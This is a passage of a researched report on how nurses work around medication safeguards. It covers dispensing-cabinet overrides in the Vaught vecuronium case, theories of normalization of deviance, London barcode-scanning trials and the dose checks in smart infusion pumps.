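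These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bosen was describing a technical fault and the nurses were describing a practice. Murphey arrived on December 24, when, according to Bosen, the trouble was already over. If Vaught's count of the overrides for Murphey is right, nurses were still overriding routinely. ISMP gives a similar figure of almost two dozen, by various nurses. The practice may have outlasted the fault, which would be an example of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, or nurses may have had other reasons for overriding.

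The log supports Bosen's position that a delay did not cause this particular override, since the order reached the cabinet and had a pharmacist's approval within two minutes. It is less clear that managers told nurses to override. Gulley's testimony supports the claim that nurses were free to do so, but the claim that they were told to rests mainly on Vaught's word.

Written policy allowed a nurse to skip the pharmacist's review only when a delay would harm the patient. Murphey was anxious before a scan that staff could have rescheduled, so the override broke the written rule even if it followed normal practice.

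### What the hospital disclosed

A risk manager told inspectors that the hospital had immediately informed the family of a possible medication error. Murphey's chart contained no record of that conversation or of the injection. Vaught said a manager had told her the new system would record the drug automatically.

A doctor reported the death to the county medical examiner. An official there recalled being told of a possible medication error, but only as hearsay and with no drug named, so the office declined the case. The death certificate gave the cause as natural. UF Health attributes this to Vaught's failure to record the vecuronium in the chart. That cannot fully explain it, because Vaught had told Murphey's doctors about the drug, and one of them wrote that evening that an incorrect medication might have contributed to the cardiac arrest.

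Vanderbilt did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to. According to a timeline from UTCLE, a provider of legal education, the hospital fired Vaught on January 3, 2018, for not following the five rights. That month, the hospital reached a settlement that barred the family from speaking publicly about the error. Regulators learned of the death only from an anonymous tip on October 3.

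The inspectors arrived at the end of that month and concluded that the hospital's failures put all its patients in "immediate jeopardy". CMS warned that it would end the hospital's Medicare agreement on December 9 (*CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*, Becker's Hospital Review), but it accepted a plan of correction on November 29 (*Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*, Nashville Medical News, 2018). In the plan, the hospital agreed to set monitoring requirements for high-alert drugs, retrain its nurses, and check five patients' charts on each unit every week for three months.

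An agent of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation testified that the state health department had found Vanderbilt "carried a heavy burden of responsibility". The department did not punish the hospital because, according to one of the department's lawyers, it could discipline a malpractice error only if the error amounted to gross negligence. The agent had investigated only Vaught.

The department had initially closed Vaught's case without action too. After prosecutors charged her in February 2019, it reopened the case, and the nursing board revoked her license in July 2021.

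### The trial

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, which under Tennessee law means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death. They argued that she had ignored her training, the cabinet's warnings and the label. One prosecutor said she "couldn't bother to pay attention", and a nursing expert compared her conduct to drunk driving. The prosecutors held that the missing scanner did not excuse her, because a nurse without one should rely on the five rights.

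ISMP objected that this confused breaking a rule with disregarding a risk. A drunk driver knows the danger, but Vaught had watched colleagues override the cabinet without harm and believed she was holding Versed, so she probably saw no serious risk. ISMP also argued that the five rights are goals, and that a hospital can hold nurses responsible only for following the procedures it provides for meeting them. It thought the hospital should have consoled Vaught for the mistake and coached her about the risky choices. It added that prosecutors would not have brought charges if Murphey had survived, though Vaught's conduct would have been the same.

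ISMP's account of the override is convincing. Its account of the unread label is less so, because there is no evidence that Vanderbilt's nurses routinely gave injections without reading the name of the drug. The nurse's silence about risk may mean that she considered the risk and thought it small, or that she didn't think about it at all, and a person can be negligent in either case.

On March 25, 2022, the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Criminally negligent homicide can apply to a defendant who should have noticed a risk but did not. The verdict is therefore consistent with ISMP's main argument, that Vaught did not knowingly take a deadly risk.

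She could have gone to prison for up to eight years. *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary tale* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the judge gave her three years' probation. The outcome might have been different in Florida, which, according to UF Health, has no equivalent offense and requires "culpable negligence", meaning gross and flagrant disregard for human life.

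### Five letters instead of two

After the case became public, ISMP asked cabinet makers to require at least five letters for override searches. Omnicell and BD, which make nearly all the cabinets in American hospitals, both agreed. But KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found in spring 2022 that progress had been slow. Omnicell had added a five-letter search in 2020 but left it off by default, so its cabinets still accepted a single letter. BD had raised its default to three letters in 2019 and planned to raise it to five later in 2022.

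By then, hospital staff had reported at least seven more mix-ups or near misses after searches with three letters or fewer. One happened a few weeks after Vaught's arrest and involved the same two drugs. In another, a nurse gave the painkiller ketorolac instead of the anesthetic ketamine, and the patient needed treatment for bleeding.

ISMP's *Call to Action* reports that both companies offered the feature by 2024, but hospitals had to switch it on. Many had not done so. *Hospital pharmacies*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that about a third of hospitals in the 2023 survey required five or more characters and 67.4% required four or fewer. Only 21.6% of the pharmacy directors surveyed replied, so the true share could be quite different. The 67.4% also includes both hospitals that require four letters and those that accept one. Three letters would probably have prevented Vaught's mistake,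 so some of these hospitals already had protection against it.

Requiring more letters in a search would not have helped Vaught find the drug she wanted. Typing "VERSE" into a cabinet that searches by generic name brings up nothing, so she would still have had to change the setting, think of midazolam or call the pharmacy. That is much safer than a list with a paralytic at the top. But ISMP also asked for cabinets to search brand and generic names together, which would have let her find the drug by its brand name and removed her reason to override.

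The five-letter search can also stop staff from finding the drugs they need. Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals, switched it on and found that some staff spelled morphine "M-O-R-F-I-N-E". So many nurses misspelled tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot, that the chain posted reminders of the spelling. Michelle Lehner, a nurse near Atlanta, searched for the anti-inflammatory drug Solu-Medrol for almost 20 minutes without finding it because she had left out the hyphen. She eventually took it from an old cart that the hospital kept for power outages. Lehner would prefer that hospitals isolate dangerous drugs like vecuronium instead of making every drug harder to find.

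Five letters may also be too few, since hydroxychloroquine and hydroxyzine share their first seven. ISMP describes a 2024 study of the most similar names in real hospital drug lists. Among high-alert drugs, the closest pair on a list most often shared its first six characters. ISMP's former president, Michael Cohen, had predicted that five letters would prevent nearly all such errors, but he was talking about the drugs in a single cabinet, which holds far fewer than a hospital's full list. ISMP now wants cabinets to require more letters until only one drug is left.

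Hospitals have also made changes that don't depend on spelling. Many now keep paralytics in sealed kits or wrap the vials in red warning sleeves, and many require a barcode scan wherever patients receive drugs, including radiology.

### How common overrides still are

Requiring more letters makes an override safer but doesn't reduce how often staff use it. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing cabinet for medicines* reviewed research on the cabinets and found many reports of needlessly frequent overrides. The causes included queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the hospital allowed. Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022), in *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, found that staff at one children's hospital often used overrides without an emergency even in the emergency department, where nurses have the best reason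 to override. According to AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, ISMP has found that staff too often see an override as a routine step.

None of this gives a national override rate or shows whether overrides have become less common since 2017. Records can also be poor. *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025), a VA OIG audit of American veterans' hospitals, examined cases where staff took high-risk drugs from one type of cabinet under generic information instead of a patient's name. The auditors estimated that hospitals could not fully account for 46% of 23,500 such removals in a year. These were not necessarily overrides, but in both cases a manager can't judge whether a removal was justified without knowing which patient it was for.

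### Error reporting and the law

ISMP predicted that the verdict would discourage staff from reporting errors and drive nurses out of the profession. Vaught had admitted her mistake to the doctors, her employer, investigators and the nursing board, and prosecutors repeatedly used those admissions against her. After the trial, a nurse who made an error would have good reason to call a lawyer before filling in an incident report.

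ISMP made its prediction soon after the verdict and had no data on the effect. Some staff kept reporting errors after Vaught's arrest, and the seven later mix-ups came to light through their confidential reports to ISMP. But those reports can't show how many people kept quiet. Hospitals don't have to report most drug mix-ups, so even a large fall in reporting would be hard to detect.

Kentucky's legislature responded to the case by unanimously passing a bill to give health workers immunity for mistakes on the job, and the bill became law in 2024. How much such a law would have helped Vaught depends on how it treats gross negligence, because one of her two convictions was for gross neglect.

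## Australian and American nurses: why hospitals tolerate workarounds

Few of the workarounds described so far were secret. Dutch nurses skipped scans while an observer stood beside them, and at RaDonda Vaught's trial a former colleague testified that nurses throughout the hospital could override the cabinets. Yet the obstacles that led to the workarounds often stayed in place, partly because a nurse who gets past an obstacle rarely tells anyone who could remove it.

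### Obstacles that nobody reports

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) spent 239 hours watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals, and later interviewed 12 nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals because they had a reputation for excellent nursing. The ninth, a small community hospital, accounted for about a third of the observation hours.

The researchers recorded 194 failures, or one every 74 minutes. In 166 of these, which they call problems, the nurse could not do a task as planned, usually because a drug, a piece of equipment or some information was missing. The other 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or unnecessarily. In one, staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before a specialist reviewed the case and cancelled it. Most of the failures did not involve safety devices, so the study shows how nurses deal with obstacles in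 general, not how often they bypass safeguards.

Tucker and Edmondson distinguish two ways nurses respond to obstacles. In first-order problem solving, the nurse gets past the obstacle and carries on. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. In second-order problem solving, the nurse also does something about the cause. In one case, an inexperienced intensive care nurse transferred a sleeping child and wrongly left a specialized bed on the cancer ward. The ward's nurse returned the bed and also phoned the other unit's manager to explain the mistake, so that it would not happen again.

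The researchers counted a response as second-order if the nurse did anything to draw attention to the problem. Even by this lenient standard, only 7% of responses qualified, or about a dozen in 239 hours. Nurses who needed help often asked someone they were friendly with instead of the person best able to correct the fault. The observers could have missed complaints that nurses made later, at a staff meeting for example, but it would take a great many of these to raise the percentage substantially.

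Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or about 7%, coping with these failures. Tucker and Edmondson use a slightly higher figure, 8%, to estimate that a 200-bed hospital loses $256,000 worth of nursing time a year. Much of this time never appeared in a budget, because nurses made it up themselves. Of the nurses the researchers watched for a whole shift, nine out of ten stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes.

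### Pride, efficiency and distant managers

Typical problems, such as a missing drug or an ordinary meal tray for a patient with diabetes, were not hard to solve. The nurses were not lazy either, since they worked unpaid hours. Tucker and Edmondson instead blame three things that hospitals usually consider strengths.

The first is pride in coping alone. Hospitals teach nurses to take personal responsibility for the problems they encounter, and seven of the nine nurses who discussed it said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle. The nurse who fetched the linen said that "working around problems is just part of my job". Nurses could also look incompetent if they asked for help.

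Hospitals also run their units for efficiency, with no spare nursing time. Reporting a missing drug takes a few minutes away from today's patients, while the benefit goes to a later shift. The Dutch finding that nurses with more patients used more workarounds fits this explanation, although it concerned skipped steps rather than unreported problems.

The third is that managers are remote from the work. Hospitals had "empowered" nursing units to run without a manager's direct help, but 91% of the problems involved a breakdown in getting materials or information to the nurse, often from another department. A ward nurse has little power over the pharmacy or the supply room. A manager has more, but 70% of the nurses interviewed believed that their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own. Managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were present on the unit.

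Tucker and Edmondson argue that these causes reinforce each other. Nurses who spend their time fetching linen have less time to find out why it ran out, so it runs out again. Over months this wears nurses down, and exhausted nurses are even less likely to look for the cause. A manager who hears no complaints may conclude that everything works. This part of the argument is more speculative than the counts, because it rests on a few interviews and the researchers did not measure burnout.

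They advise valuing the "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the department responsible. But complaining only helps if someone acts on it. One nurse said that colleagues used to suggest changes but gave up because nobody seemed to listen.

### Skill and rule-breaking in two Australian hospitals

Nurses may also keep quiet about workarounds because they are unsure whether to be proud or ashamed of them. Debono and colleagues studied how nurses on six Australian wards felt about their own workarounds. A researcher observed all or part of 91 shifts, including nights and weekends, and the study also included 46 interviews and seven focus groups. The 113 participants were 106 nurses and seven staff who had set up the hospitals' electronic medication systems.

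The paper came out in 2025, but its observations are older. Debono had described a study with the same design in a doctoral thesis that was under embargo until April 2017. The paper's description of the six wards does not mention barcode scanning. Nurses were supposed to wheel a computer to the bedside, check the drug and the patient against the record there, and sign for each dose as they gave it. For some drugs, a second nurse had to accompany them as a witness.

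Some nurses described workarounds as resourceful or "thinking outside the box". One took it as a compliment when a colleague signed as a witness without watching, because it showed trust in her. Others lowered their voices and called similar workarounds "dodgy" or "naughty".

Some nurses denied practices that the researcher had routinely seen. One said in a private interview that they never used workarounds, although the researcher had watched them do so. The same nurse later agreed, in a group discussion with senior staff, that workarounds were a normal part of the day. The nurse may have feared the consequences, or may not have thought of those habits as workarounds when asked. Either way, a hospital that relies on a questionnaire to measure how often its nurses bypass a safeguard will probably get too low a figure.

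The design of a warning seemed to affect how nurses felt about giving drugs late. At one hospital, a clock symbol appeared beside the name of any patient with an overdue drug, and since each nurse had their own patients, everyone could work out who was behind. "I was beside myself when I saw that clock," one nurse said. "I'd failed." At the other hospital, teams shared the work and the warning appeared only in the patient's record. Nurses there mostly treated it as a useful reminder. The hospitals differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the clock.

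Nurses at both hospitals used workarounds to stay on schedule. Some prepared several patients' tablets at once and lined up the cups, with bed numbers written on alcohol wipes. Some marked an overdue drug as "delayed", which cleared the warning. Others gave a drug early, signed for it at the scheduled time, and told colleagues informally so nobody would give it again. The electronic record then showed the dose as on time. Staff who supported the system acknowledged they had to guess from its data what nurses had done.

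Whether a workaround was acceptable depended on the ward. Nurses who moved between wards said they followed local custom. Staff on some wards frowned on workarounds. Some nurses admired this, but others pointed out that the staff on one such ward often worked through their breaks and went home late.

Nurses also believed that managers knew what was going on and "turned a blind eye". Hospital policy reserved a ward's keys for permanent staff, but a group of nurses at one nursing station said the hospital would put a temporary nurse in charge when it was short-staffed. One temporary nurse expected to be "hung out to dry" for breaking the rule if anything went wrong, even though the hospital had left them no way to follow it.

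### Three accounts of drift

An occasional shortcut can become the normal way of working without anyone deciding it should. The three best-known explanations come from Diane Vaughan, Jens Rasmussen and René Amalberti.

Vaughan, an American sociologist, developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, notes that NASA had known for at least five years about failures of the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers accepted the seals' erosion because nothing bad had immediately followed, according to *Out of this world*, a 2025 article on what surgeons can learn from NASA. The same thing happened before Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003. Debris had come off the fuel tank on every previous shuttle flight, and as engineers got used to it, they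 rated the danger lower and lower.

Vaughan's account predicts that people will stop seeing a departure from the rules as a departure, and that newcomers will notice it most. Banja gives an example from a physician who, as a medical student, watched a surgeon twice touch an instrument to his face mask, which made the instrument unsterile, and carry on operating. Nobody in the room objected. When the student asked about it, a nurse said it was no big deal because they would give the patient plenty of antibiotics. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a study based on the accounts of hospital staff, one participant described a clinician who had arrived from elsewhere and found the hospital's process for requesting blood oddly loose, but who said that after a while you just accept it.

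In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen puts more weight on pressure than on perception. He describes work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes broke; beyond the second, the workload becomes unbearable; beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers demand efficiency to stay away from the first boundary, and staff save effort to stay away from the second. Both push the work toward the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do a job, and the variations that save time or effort tend to last.

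Organizations usually protect against serious accidents with several defences, and Rasmussen argues that this makes the drift harder to notice because breaching one defence has no immediate, visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on the shortcuts other people take. A nurse may skip a scan because the pharmacist has already checked the drug, when the pharmacist hurried that check because the nurse would scan it. Rasmussen's own example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping company had made separate decisions about loads, schedules and docking, and none of them could see how those decisions combined.

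Rasmussen's account predicts that defences will decay as long as the pressure to cut costs dominates, even if nobody becomes careless. It also predicts that safety campaigns will work only while they continue, and that people will use part of any extra safety margin to work faster. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces this drift. Its makers built it from Rasmussen's concepts, so it is evidence that his account is coherent, but not that hospitals behave this way.

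Amalberti, a French safety researcher, applied Rasmussen's idea to health care. In his account, people start to depart from a new rule after it slows their work down, and managers contribute by asking for better performance soon after imposing it. The departures usually settle at a level everyone tolerates, because they save time and seldom hurt anyone, but some people go further until a patient is harmed. Amalberti thinks hospitals can manage violations but not eliminate them.

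A small study at a French military hospital tested these predictions. The chief anaesthetist asked colleagues to write down, the day before each operation, which drugs they planned to use and how they would keep the patient's airway open. Investigators checked 717 patients' records without telling the other anaesthetists. On average, the anaesthetists had recorded 62% of these details before the rule and 78% just after it. The figure had barely changed after six months, but after a year it had fallen almost to its original level. One senior doctor had never seen the point of the rule, and another had stopped following it. Nobody sent reminders, and breaking the rule had no visible consequences. A safeguard with a more obvious purpose might last longer.

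The three accounts suggest different remedies. If Vaughan is right, a hospital should listen to new staff and outsiders before they get used to its habits. Rasmussen's account implies that this will achieve little while the workload stays the same. He recommends showing people where the limit of safe work is and letting them practise near it. On Amalberti's account, a hospital would have staff openly discuss which departures from the rules they can tolerate, and would deal firmly with the few people who go much further than the rest.

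### How rarely one nurse would see harm

All three accounts depend on harm being too rare for people to learn from. A rough calculation shows how rare it could be for one nurse, but the inputs are assumptions because the studies described so far give no rate of injury per skipped scan.

Suppose a nurse skips 1,000 scans a year, five on each of 200 shifts. Suppose also that one in 500 of those scans would have caught a mistake, and that one in 100 of those mistakes injures the patient badly enough for someone to notice. Then one skipped scan in 50,000 leads to a noticeable injury, and the nurse can expect to cause one every 50 years.

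If *h* is the chance of a noticeable injury per skipped scan and *n* is the number of skipped scans, then

chance of at least one injury = 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Over ten years, *n* is 10,000 and the chance is about 18%, so more than four out of five nurses who skipped scans at this rate would never see an injury result from it. But a hospital with 1,000 such nurses would have about 20 injuries a year, spread over many wards, where they could easily look like unrelated mistakes.

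The nurse would also make about two mistakes a year that a scan would have caught, but without the scan wouldn't learn of most of them. The time saved, though, is obvious on every shift.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. In the neonatal unit mentioned earlier, preventable injuries fell by 0.43 per 1,000 doses after scanning began. If each skipped scan carried that much risk, the nurse would cause an injury roughly every two years. Even then, the nurse might not connect the injury to the skipped scan, because harm from a missed dose, for example, may appear hours later, on somebody else's shift.

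### Workarounds that protect patients

Following a safety procedure is sometimes more dangerous than working around it. Debono and colleagues often saw nurses leave the wheeled computer outside the room of a patient who had an infection or a weakened immune system. One nurse explained that nurses had to weigh the risk of spreading drug-resistant bacteria against the risk of giving a drug without the record at the bedside.

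The nurses used further workarounds to reduce the second risk. Some printed the record, used it in the room and threw it away there. Sometimes, particularly for controlled drugs, a colleague stood at the door and read out the details while the nurse prepared the drug. These nurses still checked the drug against the record, but in a way the procedure had not provided for.

Nurses faced a harder choice when a patient needed a drug, the order had expired and no doctor was available to renew it. They risked harming the patient if they withheld the drug and being disciplined if they gave it. They also had to make choices because they were short of time. One nurse said that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous drug, "the patients would die from not getting their medications". The nurse was surely exaggerating, and added that a second nurse always went along for the more complex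 or dangerous drugs.

Nurses can also catch errors that a scan can't, such as an order that a doctor has entered in the wrong patient's record. Lichtner and Dowding quote a nurse from an earlier study who would see an order for Lopressor, a heart drug, and know that it couldn't be for that patient. They call this "mindful" use of the system, meaning that the nurse keeps questioning both the technology and the prescription. A mindful nurse who departs from the procedure but still makes every check may be safer than one who, like the nurse in San Francisco with the 39 tablets, scans everything and trusts the result.

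Debono and colleagues' paper is conceptual, with no new data, and it does not show how often workarounds are mindful. They do cite a 2020 study by Tucker and others, which suggests that the reason for a workaround matters. Workarounds that got past a failure in the hospital's operations could lead to better outcomes for patients, while those that merely avoided a process were associated with worse ones.

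Good intentions don't distinguish the two. Banja describes a phlebotomist in a neonatal unit who tore a fingertip off her glove before drawing blood. She said she couldn't feel the baby's vein through latex and wanted to avoid repeated needle sticks. Like the nurses outside the isolation rooms, she was thinking of the patient, but she was exposing newborns to infection. Her supervisor had to confront her three times before she stopped.

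Tucker and Edmondson's objection applies even to workarounds that are good for the patient, because people have less reason to mention a workaround the better it works. The nurse with the linen helped her own patients and brought back extra sets for her colleagues, which may have left the other unit short. The people who supply linen learned nothing. Similarly, a colleague reading from the doorway protects one patient, but the next nurse will need a colleague at the door too, and whoever buys the hospital's computers may never hear that nurses can't take them into isolation rooms.

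This is a good argument for reporting workarounds, but not for refusing to use them. The nurse at the isolation room was probably right to leave the computer outside, and the hospital still needed to know. But it is unreasonable to expect nurses to report a practice that could get them disciplined. In her thesis, Debono warned that useful workarounds would stay "underground" unless the people who design systems and policies took account of what nurses think good nursing requires.

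Debono and colleagues propose sorting policies into three colours. Nurses could work around a green policy when doing so helped the patient, would need a senior colleague's guidance for an orange one, and could never work around a red one. The proposal would at least make some workarounds safe to talk about. It could also let a hospital avoid deciding what to do about a bad rule by calling it green. Debono and colleagues would scrap some rules altogether, such as bedside double-checks, which research has found add little safety unless the two nurses check independently.

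### What managers gain from not looking

Managers benefit most immediately by getting the work done with the staff they have. Workarounds and unpaid overtime cover the gap between what the rules require and what the hospital has paid for. If managers looked closely, they would have to hire people, fix equipment or drop rules, or else enforce the rules and accept that some patients would get their drugs late.

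Managers who tolerate workarounds also avoid trouble with colleagues and superiors. Banja argues that supervisors often soften bad news when they report it to their superiors, because violations make their own unit look bad. He gives the example of a hospital whose only neurosurgeon behaves badly. If the administrators confront him, he may leave and the hospital may lose a good deal of revenue, so they persuade themselves that an accident is unlikely. On the assumptions used above, the manager of ten nurses who skip scans could expect one noticeable injury in five years, while a crackdown might bring complaints about late drugs within days.

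Finally, an unenforced rule protects the organization if something goes wrong, because a hospital that openly approved the workaround would share the blame. Rasmussen points out that after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice, and that this person is likely to be punished. The nurses who talked about being hung out to dry expected this, and Vaught's prosecution after an override shows that their fear has some basis.

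This evidence doesn't prove that managers look away on purpose. Most of it is nurses' accounts of what they believed their managers knew or wanted, and Banja's article is an argument illustrated with cases. Managers can also get used to a problem or not hear about it. *Translating concerns into action* evaluated a scheme on British medical wards that used regular briefings to bring problems to managers' attention. One manager said that without the scheme you wouldn't necessarily have noticed a particular issue, because it was just part of daily life in the health service. A senior nurse described a patient who had been waiting three days for a heart scan. Before the briefings, she had not seen the importance of such delays, but now she told the matron or the bed manager, or went to the department to ask why the scan had not been done.

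## London wards and American infusion pumps: attempts to raise use of a safeguard

A hospital that wants fewer workarounds can try to persuade staff to use the safeguard or fix whatever makes it hard to use. Researchers in London tested persuasion on nurses who rarely used their barcode scanners. Several American hospitals put more effort into fixing the safeguard, mainly the software that checks doses in infusion pumps.

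### Similar obstacles, different habits

A London NHS trust (a group of public hospitals under one management) introduced barcode scanning in 2019. It initially wanted nurses to scan half of the doses that had a usable barcode. Two years later, at one of its hospitals, nurses scanned more than 10% of these doses on only six of the 15 wards with scanners.

*Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* (Grailey, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) compared three of those wards. The researchers tried to choose wards with similar sizes, layouts and patients, and they interviewed 27 nurses.

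| Ward | Scannable doses scanned | Patients scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | 39.4% | 18% |
| Urology and general surgery | 17% | 8% |
| Gastroenterology | 6.7% | 4% |

Nurses on all three wards disliked the new drug trolley, which was heavy, had a fixed height and left no room for their legs. Nurses on both the highest- and lowest-scanning wards had trouble getting some drugs to scan. All of them thought scanning was good for patients' safety. The wards differed most clearly in whether anyone expected nurses to scan. An orthopaedic nurse found it "incomprehensible" that staff wouldn't scan, while a gastroenterology nurse said, "I don't get in trouble if I don't use it."

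Grailey and colleagues conclude that a ward's culture helps nurses overcome the obstacles. This is plausible, but the obstacles may also have been worse on some wards than on others. One orthopaedic nurse said there were enough trolleys that nobody had to fight over them, while gastroenterology nurses talked about being short-staffed. The interviews lasted 10 to 20 minutes and the researchers watched only three drug rounds, so they could list the obstacles on each ward but not measure how bad they were.

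Even the strong culture had limited effect. An orthopaedic nurse said there were "no issues with compliance" because the manager enforced scanning, but nurses on that ward failed to scan three in five scannable drugs and four in five wristbands.

The researchers also noticed that nurses seemed relieved when a scanner didn't work. The hospital had kept its old method of recording doses for drugs without barcodes, and a broken scanner gave nurses a legitimate reason to use the old method.

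### Weekly feedback on five wards

In *Raising the barcode*, Grailey, Brazier and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback could change these habits. For 18 weeks from August 2021, five wards received weekly feedback on their scanning, while 14 others carried on as before. The researchers designed the feedback with nurses. According to *Research shows simple feedback dramatically improves NHS staff engagement with barcode scanning*, by Scan4Safety, an NHS program that promotes scanning, senior staff delivered the feedback, which included some friendly competition and focused on achievements rather than failures. The feedback fitted into existing ward handovers and cost almost nothing.

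To estimate the effect, the researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis:

effect = (change on the feedback wards) − (change on the other wards over the same period)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all the wards equally, such as a software update or a wave of Covid. The estimated effect was a rise of 23.1 percentage points in the scanning rate, from 15.0% to 38.1%.

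The gain was 26.3 points in the first six weeks and then levelled off. If 26.3 was the average for those weeks, the gain must have averaged about 21.5 over the other twelve, so the effect may have shrunk slightly.

This is the best-controlled evidence on how to get nurses to scan more, though the researchers chose the five wards instead of assigning them at random. Feedback more than doubled scanning and cost almost nothing, but nurses still gave six in ten doses without scanning. Grailey and colleagues ultimately wanted them to scan 95%.

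The plateau has at least two possible explanations. The novelty may have worn off, in which case a new campaign might help. Or nurses may have started scanning everything that was easy to scan, leaving the doses where the trolley, the wireless signal or the barcode got in the way, and feedback can't fix those problems. The trial's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The trial may also complicate the comparison of the three wards. Both studies seem to come from the same trust, and the rates in the table date from November 2021, when the trial was running. If orthopaedics was one of the five feedback wards, the feedback could explain some of its lead.

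### Sixteen months at another trust

*Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025) followed five wards at another London trust for 16 months after it introduced scanners, from April 2019 to July 2020. The researchers used electronic records of 613,868 doses and watched nurses in other parts of the trust.

| Ward | Drugs scanned at the start | Drugs scanned in July 2020 |
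|---|---|---|
| Acute medicine | About 25% | About 5% |
| Neurology, first ward | About 25% | About 10% |
| Neurology, second ward | Under 20% | Over 55% |
| Urology, two wards | Over 50% | About half the starting rate |

On the second neurology ward, a senior staff nurse had started a campaign in July 2019 that recognized the nurses who scanned most, with the slogan "we scan because we can". The two neurology wards gave similar numbers of doses a day, but over the whole period nurses scanned 44.2% of drugs on the ward with the campaign and 7% on the other.

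The campaign included encouragement, but senior nurses also asked their colleagues what was wrong with the system and tried to fix it, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from motivation. The campaign also covered only one ward, where a nurse cared enough to start it. It was still running when the data ended, so it is unclear whether the habit would have lasted without it. At the French military hospital described earlier, a new rule lost nearly all its effect within a year when nobody sent reminders.

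Covid may have worsened the decline on the other wards, since it affected practices such as taking scanners into isolation rooms. The ward with the campaign improved despite the pandemic.

The study also gives a reason to distrust the explanations nurses enter when they don't scan. On four of the five wards, the most common explanation was "barcode unreadable", the first option on the menu. Observers elsewhere in the trust saw nurses click past the prompt without trying to scan. A hospital that relied on these explanations might buy new labels when it needed more scanners or nurses.

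When nurses did scan, the alerts were often useful. In September 2020, four of the wards recorded 586 mismatch alerts, and nurses changed what they were doing after 216 of them (37%). They did so after 93 of the 114 alerts about the wrong wristband. Some alerts did not involve an error, for example when a nurse used two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose. But a nurse who changes course after scanning the wrong person's wristband has probably avoided a mistake.

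### What scanning costs in time

In interviews, a gastroenterology nurse called scanning time-consuming, while an orthopaedic nurse said it streamlined the drug round. Barakat and Franklin timed ten morning rounds on each of the two London surgical wards. Rounds took 67.8 minutes on average without scanners and 68.0 minutes with them.

Nurses took an average of 2.3 minutes per dose on the ward with scanners and 4.2 minutes on the ward without, but they also gave more doses per round on the scanning ward, an average of 29 compared with 17. Some of the work, such as walking to the bed and opening the record, takes about as long for one drug as for six, so the average time per dose falls when patients take more drugs. The time per patient was slightly higher with scanners (16.0 minutes against 14.1), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

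The ward with scanners also had new drug carts, which saved trips to the medicines room, and nurses there could sign for all of a patient's doses at once. The study suggests that scanning doesn't have to make a drug round longer, at least when the equipment is new and nearly everything scans.

### Better labels and better scanners

Making drugs easier to scan doesn't guarantee that nurses will scan patients. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* reports that after a hospital began supplying drugs in barcoded single doses, nurses scanned 55.9% of the drugs. They scanned the patient's wristband for only 13.6% of doses, up from 8.3% before the change. When nurses scan only the drug, the hospital can confirm that it matches an order, but not that the right patient is getting it.

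Smaller scanners might make wristbands easier to scan, since many nurses had trouble getting a cart to the bed. In *Improved Barcode Scanning for Medication Administration with Mobile Devices*, Bartelt, Sandberg and colleagues (2024) found that nurses scanned more often with a mobile device than with a standalone scanner. The gap was largest in emergency departments, at 11.7 percentage points. The researchers work for Epic, which sells hospital record systems. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because nurses who already intend to scan may pick up the mobile device, while those who don't may record the dose at a computer.

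### How an infusion pump checks a dose

An infusion pump pushes fluid into a patient's vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump also contains a drug library, a list of drugs and dose limits that the hospital writes. The library may have several profiles, so intensive care can have different limits from an ordinary ward.

The nurse selects a profile and a drug, then enters the dose and any other required details, such as the patient's weight. The pump calculates the rate and compares the dose with the limits. A dose outside a soft limit triggers a soft stop, and one outside a hard limit triggers a hard stop, which forces the nurse to reprogram the pump. In an example from HealthLeaders, a nurse presses "603" instead of "6.3", which would deliver almost 100 times the intended amount, but the software would stop the nurse before the infusion began.

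A nurse can avoid the check by running the pump outside the library and entering only a rate and a volume. The pump then has no record of which drug is in the bag. A rate of 100 mL an hour is ordinary for salt water but could kill a patient if the bag contained a concentrated heart drug, and the pump would run at that rate either way. Hospitals need this mode because some drugs aren't in the library, but it can also be quicker, and it produces no dose alerts.

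Even when a nurse uses the drug library, the check depends on what the nurse enters. If the nurse selects the wrong drug, the pump applies the wrong limits. It also can't detect that a safe dose is going to the wrong patient.

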